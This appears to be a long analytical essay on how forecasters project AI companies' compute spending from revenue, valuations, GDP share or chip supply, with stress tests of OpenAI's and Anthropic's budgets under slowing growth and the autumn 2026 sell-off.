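The forecast for 2025 was very close to OpenAI's actual revenue and estimated compute spending. For 2026, Dean expected more revenue and less compute spending than OpenAI now plans. Dean's ratio, applied to the true revenue, gives about $30 billion of compute spending instead of the planned $50 billion, so outside money made a large difference.

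Another table in the same document puts compute spending at $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027. Dividing these figures by the same revenue gives ratios of 0.67 and 0.86, so the ratio rises instead of falling. Any ratio taken from this forecast therefore depends on which table the spending figure comes from.

Revenue influences Dean's forecast informally. For example, Meta's share of the world's chips shrinks because its mostly open-source models bring in too little money to justify building as aggressively as its rivals. But Dean gives no formula for turning lower revenue into fewer chips.

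Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends this approach to 2031 and to different regions. It draws heavily on Dean's work and uses past growth rates, supply bottlenecks and announced data centers.

Chip supply should become a better guide to spending as the leading companies grow. Epoch AI points out that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total. They could do this because other companies were using most of the world's AI compute. A company that already uses 20% of the total and multiplies its share by 1.5 each year would use all of it within four years. Before then, more money would mostly raise the price of chips unless factories could produce more of them.

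### Starting from a company's own plans

A forecaster can also rely on a company's own spending projections. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030 to study how a slowdown in compute would affect AI's "time horizon". The research organization METR defines this as the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

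In their model, AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. If compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, then their growth rates must be proportional:

**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)**

If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. Going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks (about 20 working days) takes just over four doublings. That would take two and a half years at the old pace and five years at half that pace.

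Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family have similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, although it leveled off slightly for the largest models.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. As a result, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years at 80% reliability, because AI reaches that level later and more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

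These delays depend on the assumption that the need to run experiments, rather than researchers' time, limits progress on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without more compute. If automated research makes up for some of the missing compute, the delays will be shorter.

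Revenue and valuation don't appear in these equations, but OpenAI must have considered future sales and funding when it made its projection. The forecast therefore reflects both indirectly, along with any optimism in that projection.

OpenAI has since raised its projections. It expects to spend $665 billion on training and running AI through 2030, according to The Information. It also raised its revenue forecast by about 27% and now expects to use up $111 billion more cash than before. That increase more than doubles the earlier cash figure, so the new total must be below $222 billion, or about a third of the planned compute spending. OpenAI is therefore counting on customers to pay for most of its compute. The Financial Times later put the cash needed for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, which would be 42% of the compute spending.

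If the $665 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with the $50 billion planned for 2026, spending would have to grow about 50% a year, reaching about $255 billion in 2030. That is much slower than in 2026, when OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled. If compute per dollar keeps rising 38% a year, OpenAI's computing power would roughly double each year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's development compute had been growing at almost the same rate as the time horizon. By their reasoning, the horizon would then double about every 11 months instead of every seven.

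In other forecasts, users supply the spending figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes investment as an input and projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Whitfill and colleagues also offer an online tool that accepts any spending path. Someone who thinks valuations matter could calculate a path separately and enter it.

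### A model with a valuation factor

The exception is EA Crux Project's *Compute Forecast Model Sketch*, an illustration of how such a model might look. Its code calculates compute spending for the whole AI industry:

**compute spending = AI revenue × share invested in compute × 1.5**

A note in the code describes the 1.5 multiplier as "valuation leverage". The share invested varies randomly around an average of 30%, so the industry spends about 45% of its revenue on compute. Revenue starts at $200 billion in 2024 and grows by about 20% a year.

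The equation gives compute spending of about $130 billion in 2026, when actual AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion. For 2030, it gives about $270 billion, while the sketch's own list of estimates has a median of $800 billion.

The code predicts computing power from how many chips the factories can make, not from the spending figure, so changing the valuation factor from 1.5 to 15 would leave that prediction unchanged. Because the factor is constant, the formula is equivalent to setting spending at 45% of revenue.

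The sketch's list of estimates treats valuations differently. It has spending rise by 0.9% for each 1% rise in revenue and by 0.7% for each 1% rise in valuations. If both doubled and the effects multiplied, spending would triple. But a company that keeps selling the same share of itself has only twice as much money to spend when its revenue and valuation both double. The estimates therefore seem to double-count some growth.

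The earlier estimate that OpenAI could raise 2.5 times its yearly revenue to build a data center campus included an informal valuation factor. Forecasters can also use valuations to infer what investors expect. For example, Nvidia's share price reflects the profits investors expect from AI chips, so a forecaster who assumes a profit margin and a price per chip can work out how many chips investors expect Nvidia to sell.

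| Forecast | What determines spending | Is revenue in the equation? | Is valuation in the equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Steady growth up to 1% of US GDP | No | No |
| Hyperbolic growth | Human investment, later plus AI's output | Yes, as AI's output | No |
| Davidson | Faster growth after "wake up", to 1% of world output | No | No |
| *GATE* | Expected future consumption | No | No, but expected returns have a similar effect |
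| Dean | Chip supply and the leading company's share of it | No, projected separately | No |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projection | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| EA Crux Project | Revenue share times 1.5 | Yes | Yes, as a constant |

### Why expected returns make the factor unnecessary

A valuation reflects expected profits, so multiplying a model's spending by a valuation factor counts those profits twice if the model already includes investors who look ahead. In GATE, for example, the planner compares the future benefits of compute with its cost before deciding how much to buy.

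Suppose a company can buy compute in blocks of $10 billion. The first block returns $30 billion a year later, the second $15 billion, the third $12 billion and the fourth $8 billion. Investors want a return of 10%, so each block has to bring in at least $11 billion. The company should buy three blocks, for a total of $30 billion.

This answer doesn't depend on the company's current revenue. Spending $30 billion on compute gives a compute-to-revenue ratio of 3 if revenue is $10 billion, and 1 if revenue is $30 billion. A forecaster could say the company has a high valuation factor in the first case, but that factor would result from its investment opportunities. Doubling the compute spending to account for the company's valuation would mean buying the fourth block, which loses money, and probably two more that are even worse.

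The argument works only if the company can raise the money. Investors may know less than the company does, or doubt that it will keep its customers long enough to pay them back. In that case, a model needs a limit on funding:

**compute spending = the smaller of the best budget and the money available**

The company can spend its own funds plus what it can raise on its valuation. With $20 billion, it buys only two blocks, and a higher valuation would let it buy the third. With $50 billion, a higher valuation wouldn't change how much it buys. Anthropic looked more like the second case in 2026 because it had a large unspent reserve. A multiplier would increase spending even in the second case, so a funding limit is the better way to include valuations in a model with forward-looking investors.

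GATE has no such limit, which is another reason its planner can invest $25 trillion. Davidson's "wake up" lies between the two approaches. Spending speeds up because people expect large returns, but the model doesn't calculate how much investment those returns would justify.

### Do the training shares match?

Some forecasts also assume how much of the compute budget goes to training. *GATE* puts training's share at about 90% in 2024, falling to 70% in 2028. Dean puts it at 40% from 2024 to 2026, falling to 20% by late 2027. The two figures are so far apart partly because they measure different things:

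| Source and period | Training runs | All development compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 7% | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | not disclosed | at least 66%, with internal use |
| Dean, 2024 | 40% | 65% |
| Dean, 2026 | 40% | 70% |
| Dean, late 2027 | 20% | 83% |
| *GATE*, 2024 | not separate | about 90% |
| *GATE*, 2028 | not separate | about 70% |

Dean lists experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models write) and automated research separately from training runs. Adding them together gives a figure comparable to development compute. On this measure, Dean's 65% for 2024 falls between the estimates for OpenAI with and without Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. The 70% for 2026 also fits Anthropic's accounts.

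Dean's forecast for training runs alone fits much less well. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 is less than a fifth of the 40% Dean forecast. Dean allotted only 4% to experiments, which probably explains much of the gap.

Dean's supporting figures also imply a share below 40%. They include a pre-training run that used 100,000 chips for four months and reinforcement learning that used the same number for two and a half months. That averages 54,000 chips over the year, or about 22% of the 250,000 that Dean estimated OpenAI was using. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out models that were never released, so if OpenAI also trained some of those, the true share could be between 7% and 22%.

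Final training runs in OpenAI's $665 billion plan would cost about $47 billion through 2030 if they receive 7% of the money, or $266 billion if they receive 40%.

*GATE* has no separate category for experiments. It puts all compute that isn't running AI systems into one continuous, growing training run, and counts software research as spending in money rather than compute. The closest match in company accounts is therefore all development compute, and GATE's 90% is well above any share OpenAI or Anthropic has reported. But the comparison is loose, because GATE's planner controls all the world's AI compute, much of which belongs to companies that don't develop frontier models.

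Other forecasts don't use the company's budget and instead assume that the largest training run gets a certain share of the world's compute. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's work puts this share at about 10% within a few years of "wake up", and the EA Crux Project also uses 10%. Dean's figures imply 2.4% for the run that starts in late 2024, about 5% for the one that starts in April 2026 and 3.6% by the end of 2027. With the same supply of chips, the 10% assumption gives a training run two to four times as large as Dean's.

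### Three rules from the same starting point

Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute. A forecaster could project its 2030 budget in three ways:

- **Fixed revenue share:** the company keeps spending 80% of its revenue on compute.
- **Valuation factor:** it spends half of its revenue, multiplied by a factor that depends on its valuation. The factor is 1.6 when investors value the company at 20 times its revenue and 1.15 when they value it at five times. This assumes that the company sells 6% of itself in each round and puts half the money into compute over two years.
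- **Share of GDP:** spending doubles every two and a half years, as in Cotra's model, until it reaches 1% of US GDP.

Cotra's rule is for the largest training run, but applying it to the whole budget allows a direct comparison:

| What happens by 2030 | Revenue | Valuation multiple | Fixed revenue share | Valuation factor | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps doubling every year | $800 billion | 20 | $640 billion | $640 billion | $121 billion |
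| Revenue grows eightfold, then growth slows | $400 billion | 5 | $320 billion | $230 billion | $121 billion |
| Revenue only doubles | $100 billion | 5 | $80 billion | $58 billion | $121 billion |

In the first case, the fixed share and the valuation factor produce the same budget because the multiple hasn't changed. In the second, the company's revenue is eight times as high, but investors expect less growth from then on. A forecaster who kept using the 80% share measured in 2026 would overestimate the budget by $90 billion.

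The GDP rule gives $121 billion regardless of revenue. That is the lowest figure in the first two cases and the highest in the third, where it exceeds the company's revenue. In that case, investors would have to keep funding large losses at a company whose growth had disappointed them.

The result also depends heavily on the growth rate assumed in the GDP rule. If spending grew 2.6-fold a year, Davidson's faster rate, it would reach 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, by early 2030.

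The size of the economy is more useful for checking whether the other two rules give plausible answers. In the first case, the $640 billion budget would be about 2% of a US economy of $30 trillion, twice Cotra's limit for the largest training run. One company could conceivably spend that much, but several doing so at once would need a large share of all US investment.

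## Does revenue pay for compute, or does compute produce revenue?

A forecast that estimates a company's compute from its revenue assumes that revenue comes first. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has argued that compute also drives revenue. She wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". She also believes OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute.

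The evidence is three years of figures for data center power and annualized revenue. This table adds estimates of computing power from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it:

| End of year | Power | H100 equivalents | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
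| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | about $12,000 |

Power and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Friar describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more compute. But Friar accepts that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use and sometimes falls behind it.

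The ratio of revenue to compute is steady only when compute is measured in gigawatts. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40% in two years. OpenAI's revenue per dollar spent on compute, however, rose from about $0.50 in 2024 to about $0.77 in 2025. If compute produced revenue at a fixed rate, revenue per unit of computing power should be at least as steady as revenue per gigawatt.

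### Why three years of figures can't settle it

OpenAI may buy as much compute as it can afford, in which case revenue determines compute. Pricing could also make the two rise together, because a company that wants to grow quickly might charge only enough to keep its revenue in line with its investment.

OpenAI's figures fit all of these explanations, because both series grew at nearly the same steady rate. A rule with a one-year delay in either direction then works about as well as a rule with no delay:

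| Assumption | Rule | Result for 2024 | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute produces revenue at once | $10 billion per gigawatt | $6 billion | $19 billion |
| Compute produces revenue a year later | $30 billion per gigawatt of the previous year | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| Revenue pays for compute a year later | 0.3 GW per $1 billion of the previous year | 0.6 GW | 1.8 GW |

To tell the rules apart, a forecaster needs a year in which one series speeds up or slows down before the other. Two yearly changes are unlikely to include such a year, and rounding could hide it if they did. If the true value behind 0.2 gigawatts is anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, OpenAI's power capacity could have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024.

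Better models alone are also unlikely to make revenue rise in exact proportion to compute. In well-known scaling laws, halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times as much training compute. Customers may value a small improvement highly, but nothing suggests that they should triple their spending whenever compute triples. Meanwhile, developers greatly changed how they used compute, as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning became more important.

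Serving customers is a more natural reason for proportional growth, since answering twice as many requests takes roughly twice as many chips. However, serving made up only a little over a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Between those years, its spending grew 4.4-fold on serving and 1.7-fold on development compute, while its revenue grew 3.7-fold. The close match between revenue and total power is probably partly a coincidence.

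The match does not hold over a longer period. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, so its annualized revenue at the end of 2023 was about 70 times as high. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, the 2022 revenue would correspond to about 3 megawatts, or perhaps $60 million of chips, but the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 that year cost about $800 million. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let OpenAI earn far more from each chip.

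The figures for late 2026 also fit the pattern less well. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*. It had barely risen in two months and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. That implies a target of around $60 billion, which would have been another tripling.

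OpenAI's spending, by contrast, surged in the second half of the year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If much of that money paid for capacity to serve customers, more compute didn't produce more revenue, at least not right away. Two months is a short time, though, and some of the compute may have gone to training models that OpenAI hadn't released yet.

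### Was Anthropic short of chips or customers?

Anthropic's accounts are more informative because its revenue and compute grew at very different rates. The company told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a company in that position has to pay more for extra compute, limit how much customers can use, or make new customers wait. Anthropic paid more in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute.

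Anthropic had a large unspent reserve, so money wasn't limiting its compute. It had ordered most of its capacity long before, and it struggled to get more from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Another billion dollars of revenue would therefore have bought little extra compute in the spring of 2026, though extra compute could probably have increased revenue.

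This supports Friar's view that compute can limit sales, but not the idea of a fixed ratio between compute and revenue. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending grew 4.8-fold and its revenue grew 12.3-fold. If revenue had grown only as fast as compute spending, it would have been $6.7 billion that quarter instead of $17 billion.

Revenue can outgrow compute because it depends on more than the number of chips:

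**revenue = serving compute × work done per unit of compute × price per unit of work**

Here "work" means the output that customers pay for, such as tokens. Each of these terms can change quickly. According to *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20% by using one of its own models to improve its serving software. OpenAI also cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026. At the new price, it has to sell five times as much Luna output to earn the same revenue.

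Greater efficiency can leave revenue per chip unchanged. In September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% while preserving Anthropic's margins, according to Tom's Hardware. If a task had cost the customer $1.00, including 15 cents for compute, it would now cost 60 cents, including 9 cents for compute. Anthropic could do 67% more tasks on the same chips but would earn the same amount per chip. It would earn more overall only if the lower price attracted enough work to fill additional capacity.

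Compute was a less obvious limit on revenue by the third quarter. Each additional dollar of Anthropic's compute spending came with $3.15 of additional revenue between the first and second quarters, but only $1.26 between the second and third. The high price of short-term compute explains some of that drop, and more of the new capacity may have gone to research.

Weaker demand probably mattered too. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, were encouraging staff to use internal tools, and other companies were limiting engineers' spending on AI, according to Hindustan Times. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding product, had risen tenfold since early August. Mowshowitz attributes much of Anthropic's slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, and Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation.

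A shortage of compute thus seems to have held back Anthropic's sales more in the spring than in the summer. The company still expected to rent more compute at short notice, which would make little sense if many of its chips were idle. But a company can run short of chips at busy times even while growth in demand is slowing, and the statement that "customer demand exceeds available compute" doesn't show how many sales it lost.

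### Compute for current and future sales

Serving compute limits what a company can sell today, while development compute affects what it can sell months later, when a better model comes out. Comparing their total with the same year's revenue mixes an immediate effect with a delayed one.

The difference also shows that a company can be short of compute for customers partly because it chooses to use compute for other things. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its development and internal-use compute to paying customers in the first half of 2026, serving compute would have increased by about 25%. At Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of serving costs, the extra compute could have brought in about $4 billion more.

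This is an upper estimate, because additional customers may pay less than the average one and not every chip suits both research and serving customers. Still, Anthropic either expected the research to be worth more than those sales or had much less unmet demand than assumed here. Its total compute alone isn't enough to determine how much it could have sold.

The delayed effect is harder to measure. The cost of the compute used to develop Claude Opus 4.5, for example, appears mostly in Anthropic's 2025 accounts, while much of the revenue that followed its release appears in 2026. Revenue also grows for other reasons. You and Bye expect that it would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would adopt the existing ones. That growth would require compute to serve the models but no new training.

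### How the direction changes a forecast

Suppose a popular product raises a company's revenue 10% above forecast for one year. If revenue pays for compute but compute doesn't produce revenue, the company buys 10% more compute the next year and its revenue returns to the forecast. If 10% more compute also raises revenue by 10%, both stay 10% above forecast from then on. If it raises revenue by only 5%, revenue is 5% above forecast in the next round and 2.5% above in the one after.

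If revenue only pays for compute, a delayed data center leaves sales unchanged, but if compute limits sales, the company loses revenue and has less money for its next data center. Investors' money also matters more when compute limits sales, because the compute it buys today produces revenue that can buy more compute later. A forecast that treats a funding round as a single addition to the budget would leave out that later compute.

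The evidence fits a two-way relationship with different delays. OpenAI plans infrastructure years before it needs it, and decides how much to build partly from revenue, use of its existing capacity and customers' commitments. Expected revenue therefore determines the capacity a company orders, and the capacity that later arrives limits what it can sell. A simple way to include the limit is:

**revenue = the smaller of what customers want to buy and what serving compute can supply**

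A forecaster needs a separate estimate of each. In spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue probably depended on the supply of compute. OpenAI's may have depended more on demand that autumn. However, Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* reports that Friar said in June that the company still wouldn't have enough compute in 2026.

### Forecasting in a circle

Using revenue to forecast compute is circular if the revenue forecast was itself derived from planned compute. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, bases its revenue outlook for Anthropic on planned gigawatts. It expects the company to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, and sees a path to large revenue growth "taking 'demand' as a given". This is a reasonable way to calculate how much Anthropic could sell if customers wanted all of it, but it doesn't estimate demand.

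Podcast Digest cites the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's rule of thumb that one gigawatt of capacity is worth about $10 billion a year in revenue to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts and had annual revenue of about $13 billion. Under Palihapitiya's rule, 30 gigawatts would bring in about $300 billion a year.

The mistake comes when a forecaster applies a compute-to-revenue ratio to that $300 billion. OpenAI's 2025 compute spending was about $9 billion per gigawatt of year-end capacity. If each gigawatt brings in $10 billion, the ratio is 0.9 and the forecast for compute spending is $270 billion. If each brings in only $5 billion, revenue falls to $150 billion, but the ratio rises to 1.8 and the forecast is still $270 billion. Revenue has canceled out:

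**(gigawatts × revenue per gigawatt) × (compute cost per gigawatt ÷ revenue per gigawatt) = gigawatts × compute cost per gigawatt**

The answer is just the cost of the original plan. It can look like independent confirmation that the company can afford the plan, but the calculation doesn't show whether customers will pay for it.

The $10 billion rule isn't stable across companies either. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion and, by OpenAI's estimate, 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or $6.4 billion per gigawatt. Outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Dividing their latest annualized revenue by that capacity gives $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI and $14 billion to $16 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's gross accounting for cloud sales raises its figure somewhat but can't explain most of the gap.

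Plans are also a poor starting point because companies change them. OpenAI's planned compute spending rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure is well above the $665 billion that The Information reported. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its estimate of how much cash it would use, so it was presumably counting on more revenue. A revenue forecast based on the new spending plan would then repeat OpenAI's own revenue expectations.

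### What data would settle the question

The most useful data would be monthly figures for revenue, prices and working capacity, with capacity split between serving and development. The data would also need to show how busy the serving chips were and how many requests the company refused or delayed. Fully used serving chips and refused requests would suggest a shortage of compute, while idle serving chips would suggest a shortage of customers.

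Unexpected changes in capacity would be even better evidence of causation. A construction problem that delays a data center has nothing to do with demand for the company's models. If sales repeatedly slow after such delays and recover once the chips arrive, compute is producing revenue. Morningstar's analyst wanted similar details from Anthropic: how much of its 2027 and 2028 capacity is under contract, how much is under construction, when the power will be on, and what a delay would cost.

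Anthropic's agreement to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center could help test whether added compute produces revenue. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, compared with a million or more for all of Anthropic at the end of 2025. Daily sales before and after the chips came online could show whether customers had been waiting for capacity. Quarterly accounts can't show this because Anthropic also released new models and faced stronger competition over the same months.

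Testing whether revenue pays for compute requires unexpected changes in revenue. A forecaster could check whether companies that sell more than they expected soon place larger compute orders, and whether their compute grows faster when those orders arrive 12 to 18 months later. Anthropic's jump in sales in early 2026 is large enough for such a test, but most of the capacity it ordered in response won't arrive until 2027.

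## What happens to training budgets if growth slows or valuations fall?

A company that depends on investors can lose much of its training budget when its revenue growth slows, because slower growth usually lowers its valuation multiple. Anthropic, for example, forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Its $1.5 trillion listing valuation was about 8 times that forecast and 22 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If investors came to expect half as much revenue in 2028 and still paid 8 times that amount, the valuation would fall to about 11 times current revenue, even if current sales hadn't changed.

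Multiples can also fall for reasons unrelated to the company. Mathieu Racheter of the Swiss bank Julius Baer, quoted in The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026), says expensive financing and competing demands for capital limit what investors will pay, even when earnings are strong.

### A stress test

Anthropic's listing raised about 1.5 years' revenue, at 7% dilution and a valuation of 22 times annual revenue. At 10 times annual revenue, the same dilution would have raised 0.7 years' revenue.

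Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion and expects to double it next year. Once a year, it sells a 7% stake and spends the proceeds within the year. It puts half of its revenue and half of the proceeds into compute. It is also contractually obliged to pay $60 billion for compute next year, whatever happens.

| Next year | Revenue | Multiple | New equity | Compute budget | Left after fixed payments |
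|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $100 billion | 22 | $154 billion | $127 billion | $67 billion |
| Only the multiple falls | $100 billion | 10 | $70 billion | $85 billion | $25 billion |
| Only growth slows | $60 billion | 22 | $92 billion | $76 billion | $16 billion |
| Both | $60 billion | 10 | $42 billion | $51 billion | −$9 billion |

The lower multiple cuts the compute budget by a third, and slower growth cuts it by 40%. Together they cut it by 60%, and new equity falls by 73%. Because the company still has to make its fixed payments, the smaller budget leaves it $9 billion short. It has to draw on savings, borrow, or cut spending on staff and other costs to cover the difference.

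Assuming 7% dilution may be too generous. OpenAI lowered the targets for its autumn 2026 round from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The amount fell by a third while the valuation fell by only 11%, because OpenAI planned to sell 1.6% of itself instead of 2.1%. A desperate company might instead sell a larger stake. To raise the planned $154 billion in the worst case, the invented company would have to sell 26% of itself.

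### How long would savings last?

Anthropic could get through a long slump with the roughly $237 billion it had after its listing. Its contract payments are $70.7 billion in the first year and roughly $110 billion a year after that. If its revenue stays at $68 billion a year, its non-compute costs stay at about $23 billion a year, and it raises nothing more, its savings would last until about the end of 2030, or longer if it canceled its SpaceX contract.

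OpenAI has less time. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, but its revenue run rate was stuck at about $50 billion in October and November.

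If the run rate stayed there, 2027 revenue would be $55 billion below the forecast. The effect on cash depends on whether OpenAI's contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't need. If they don't, OpenAI would lose only the gross profit on the missing sales, about $18 billion at its 2025 margin, and would use up $58 billion in cash that year. If they do, it would use up $95 billion. The $130 billion would last just over two years in the first case and less than a year and a half in the second. These estimates assume that the revenue and cash forecasts come from the same set of projections and that OpenAI can spend all of the $130 billion it reported.

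Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told colleagues earlier in the year that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. In a joint statement, Friar and Altman called any suggestion that they were pulling back on compute "ridiculous".

### What would a company cut first?

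A company can most easily save on compute it hasn't yet committed to buy. It can place fewer new orders, end short-term rentals and leave contracts that allow it. It may also cut side projects. Mint reports that OpenAI cut its video app Sora in 2026 to reduce costs.

Compute for paying customers should be among the last things companies cut, because it brings in cash immediately. At Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026, cutting $1 billion of serving costs would have reduced revenue by almost $7 billion. Nearly 100 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, so it could save compute by tightening the limits on free use for the rest. That would hurt its advertising business, which recently reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, and leave fewer people to turn into subscribers.

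Most of the cuts would therefore fall on development, mainly on experiments. Suppose serving customers takes 20% of the invented company's revenue. Its original plan leaves $107 billion for development. In the worst case, it must still pay for $60 billion of compute. Serving uses $12 billion of that, which leaves $48 billion for development, a cut of $59 billion. If final training runs were 15% of the planned development budget, canceling all of them would save only $16 billion. The other $43 billion would have to come from experiments and other research.

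The company also has a commercial reason to cut research that might pay off in three years before it cuts final training runs, which produce the next model it can sell.

A large training run is easy to postpone, though. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 while smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It did this to improve safety and security, not for financial reasons. A delay like this saves money only if the company can stop paying for the chips. Otherwise the company can use them for experiments, but its compute bill stays the same.

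Fixed contracts therefore protect research at the start of a slump, because a company that has to pay for chips anyway may as well train models on them. The cut comes a year or more later, when the capacity the company didn't order would have arrived.

### Can a company end its losses by cutting research?

In spring 2025, critics of *AI 2027* argued that AI companies could not keep spending more than they earned. Investors ultimately want profits, and venture capital funds had tolerated losses only on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's projected development budget for 2028 was $183 billion, more than the $155 billion that venture funds invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. Companies also set budgets in advance, so OpenAI could nearly run out of cash before its managers accepted that progress had stalled.

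This argument included the incorrect prediction that OpenAI would never again raise as much as the $40 billion it was then raising. A year later, technology companies and other large investors committed $122 billion to the company.

The main counterargument is that the losses come mostly from development, which a company could cut if progress stalled. Customers would keep paying for the existing models. If every developer had to cut back, none of them would fall behind.

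This is plausible for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Compute for training, research and internal use then took at least 36 of those 66 cents. It is less plausible for OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue and $19 billion of costs on top of the $15 billion it spent on research and development, although some of the $19 billion was share awards rather than cash. TechCentral.ie reports a more recent quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion, which is more than the $12.5 billion a quarter that OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026.

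Contracts that a company can't cancel weaken the counterargument further. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. Spread evenly over ten years, the minimum is about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic used only $6 billion of computing a year, it would still owe the other $5 billion. Ending research would save money on staff and future orders, but it wouldn't reduce the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon. OpenAI may have more room to back out. It has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, but TechCentral.ie describes some of its commitments as non-binding.

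A company could try to rent out its spare chips. That would work well if only one company were in trouble and its rivals still wanted more compute, but in a general slump, rental prices could collapse. A one-gigawatt data center that costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run needs about $8.5 billion a year to recover its cost over five years. Once it is built, though, its owner is better off accepting anything above $0.9 billion a year than leaving it idle. Prices could therefore fall by more than 80% before owners started switching chips off. At those prices, a company with spare capacity would recover very little of the rent it pays.

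The counterargument also assumes that rivals stop improving their models. Google could keep funding research with money from its other businesses after OpenAI had to stop. Even if nobody made progress at the frontier, cheaper models would have time to catch up. Observer argues that several models can already do most business work equally well, so businesses will choose the cheapest. A developer that cut research might then lose some of the margin it needed to become profitable.

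### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors' enthusiasm for AI weakened sharply soon after the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, reached a record on 6 October. By 20 November, the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5%, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Five days later, an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record.

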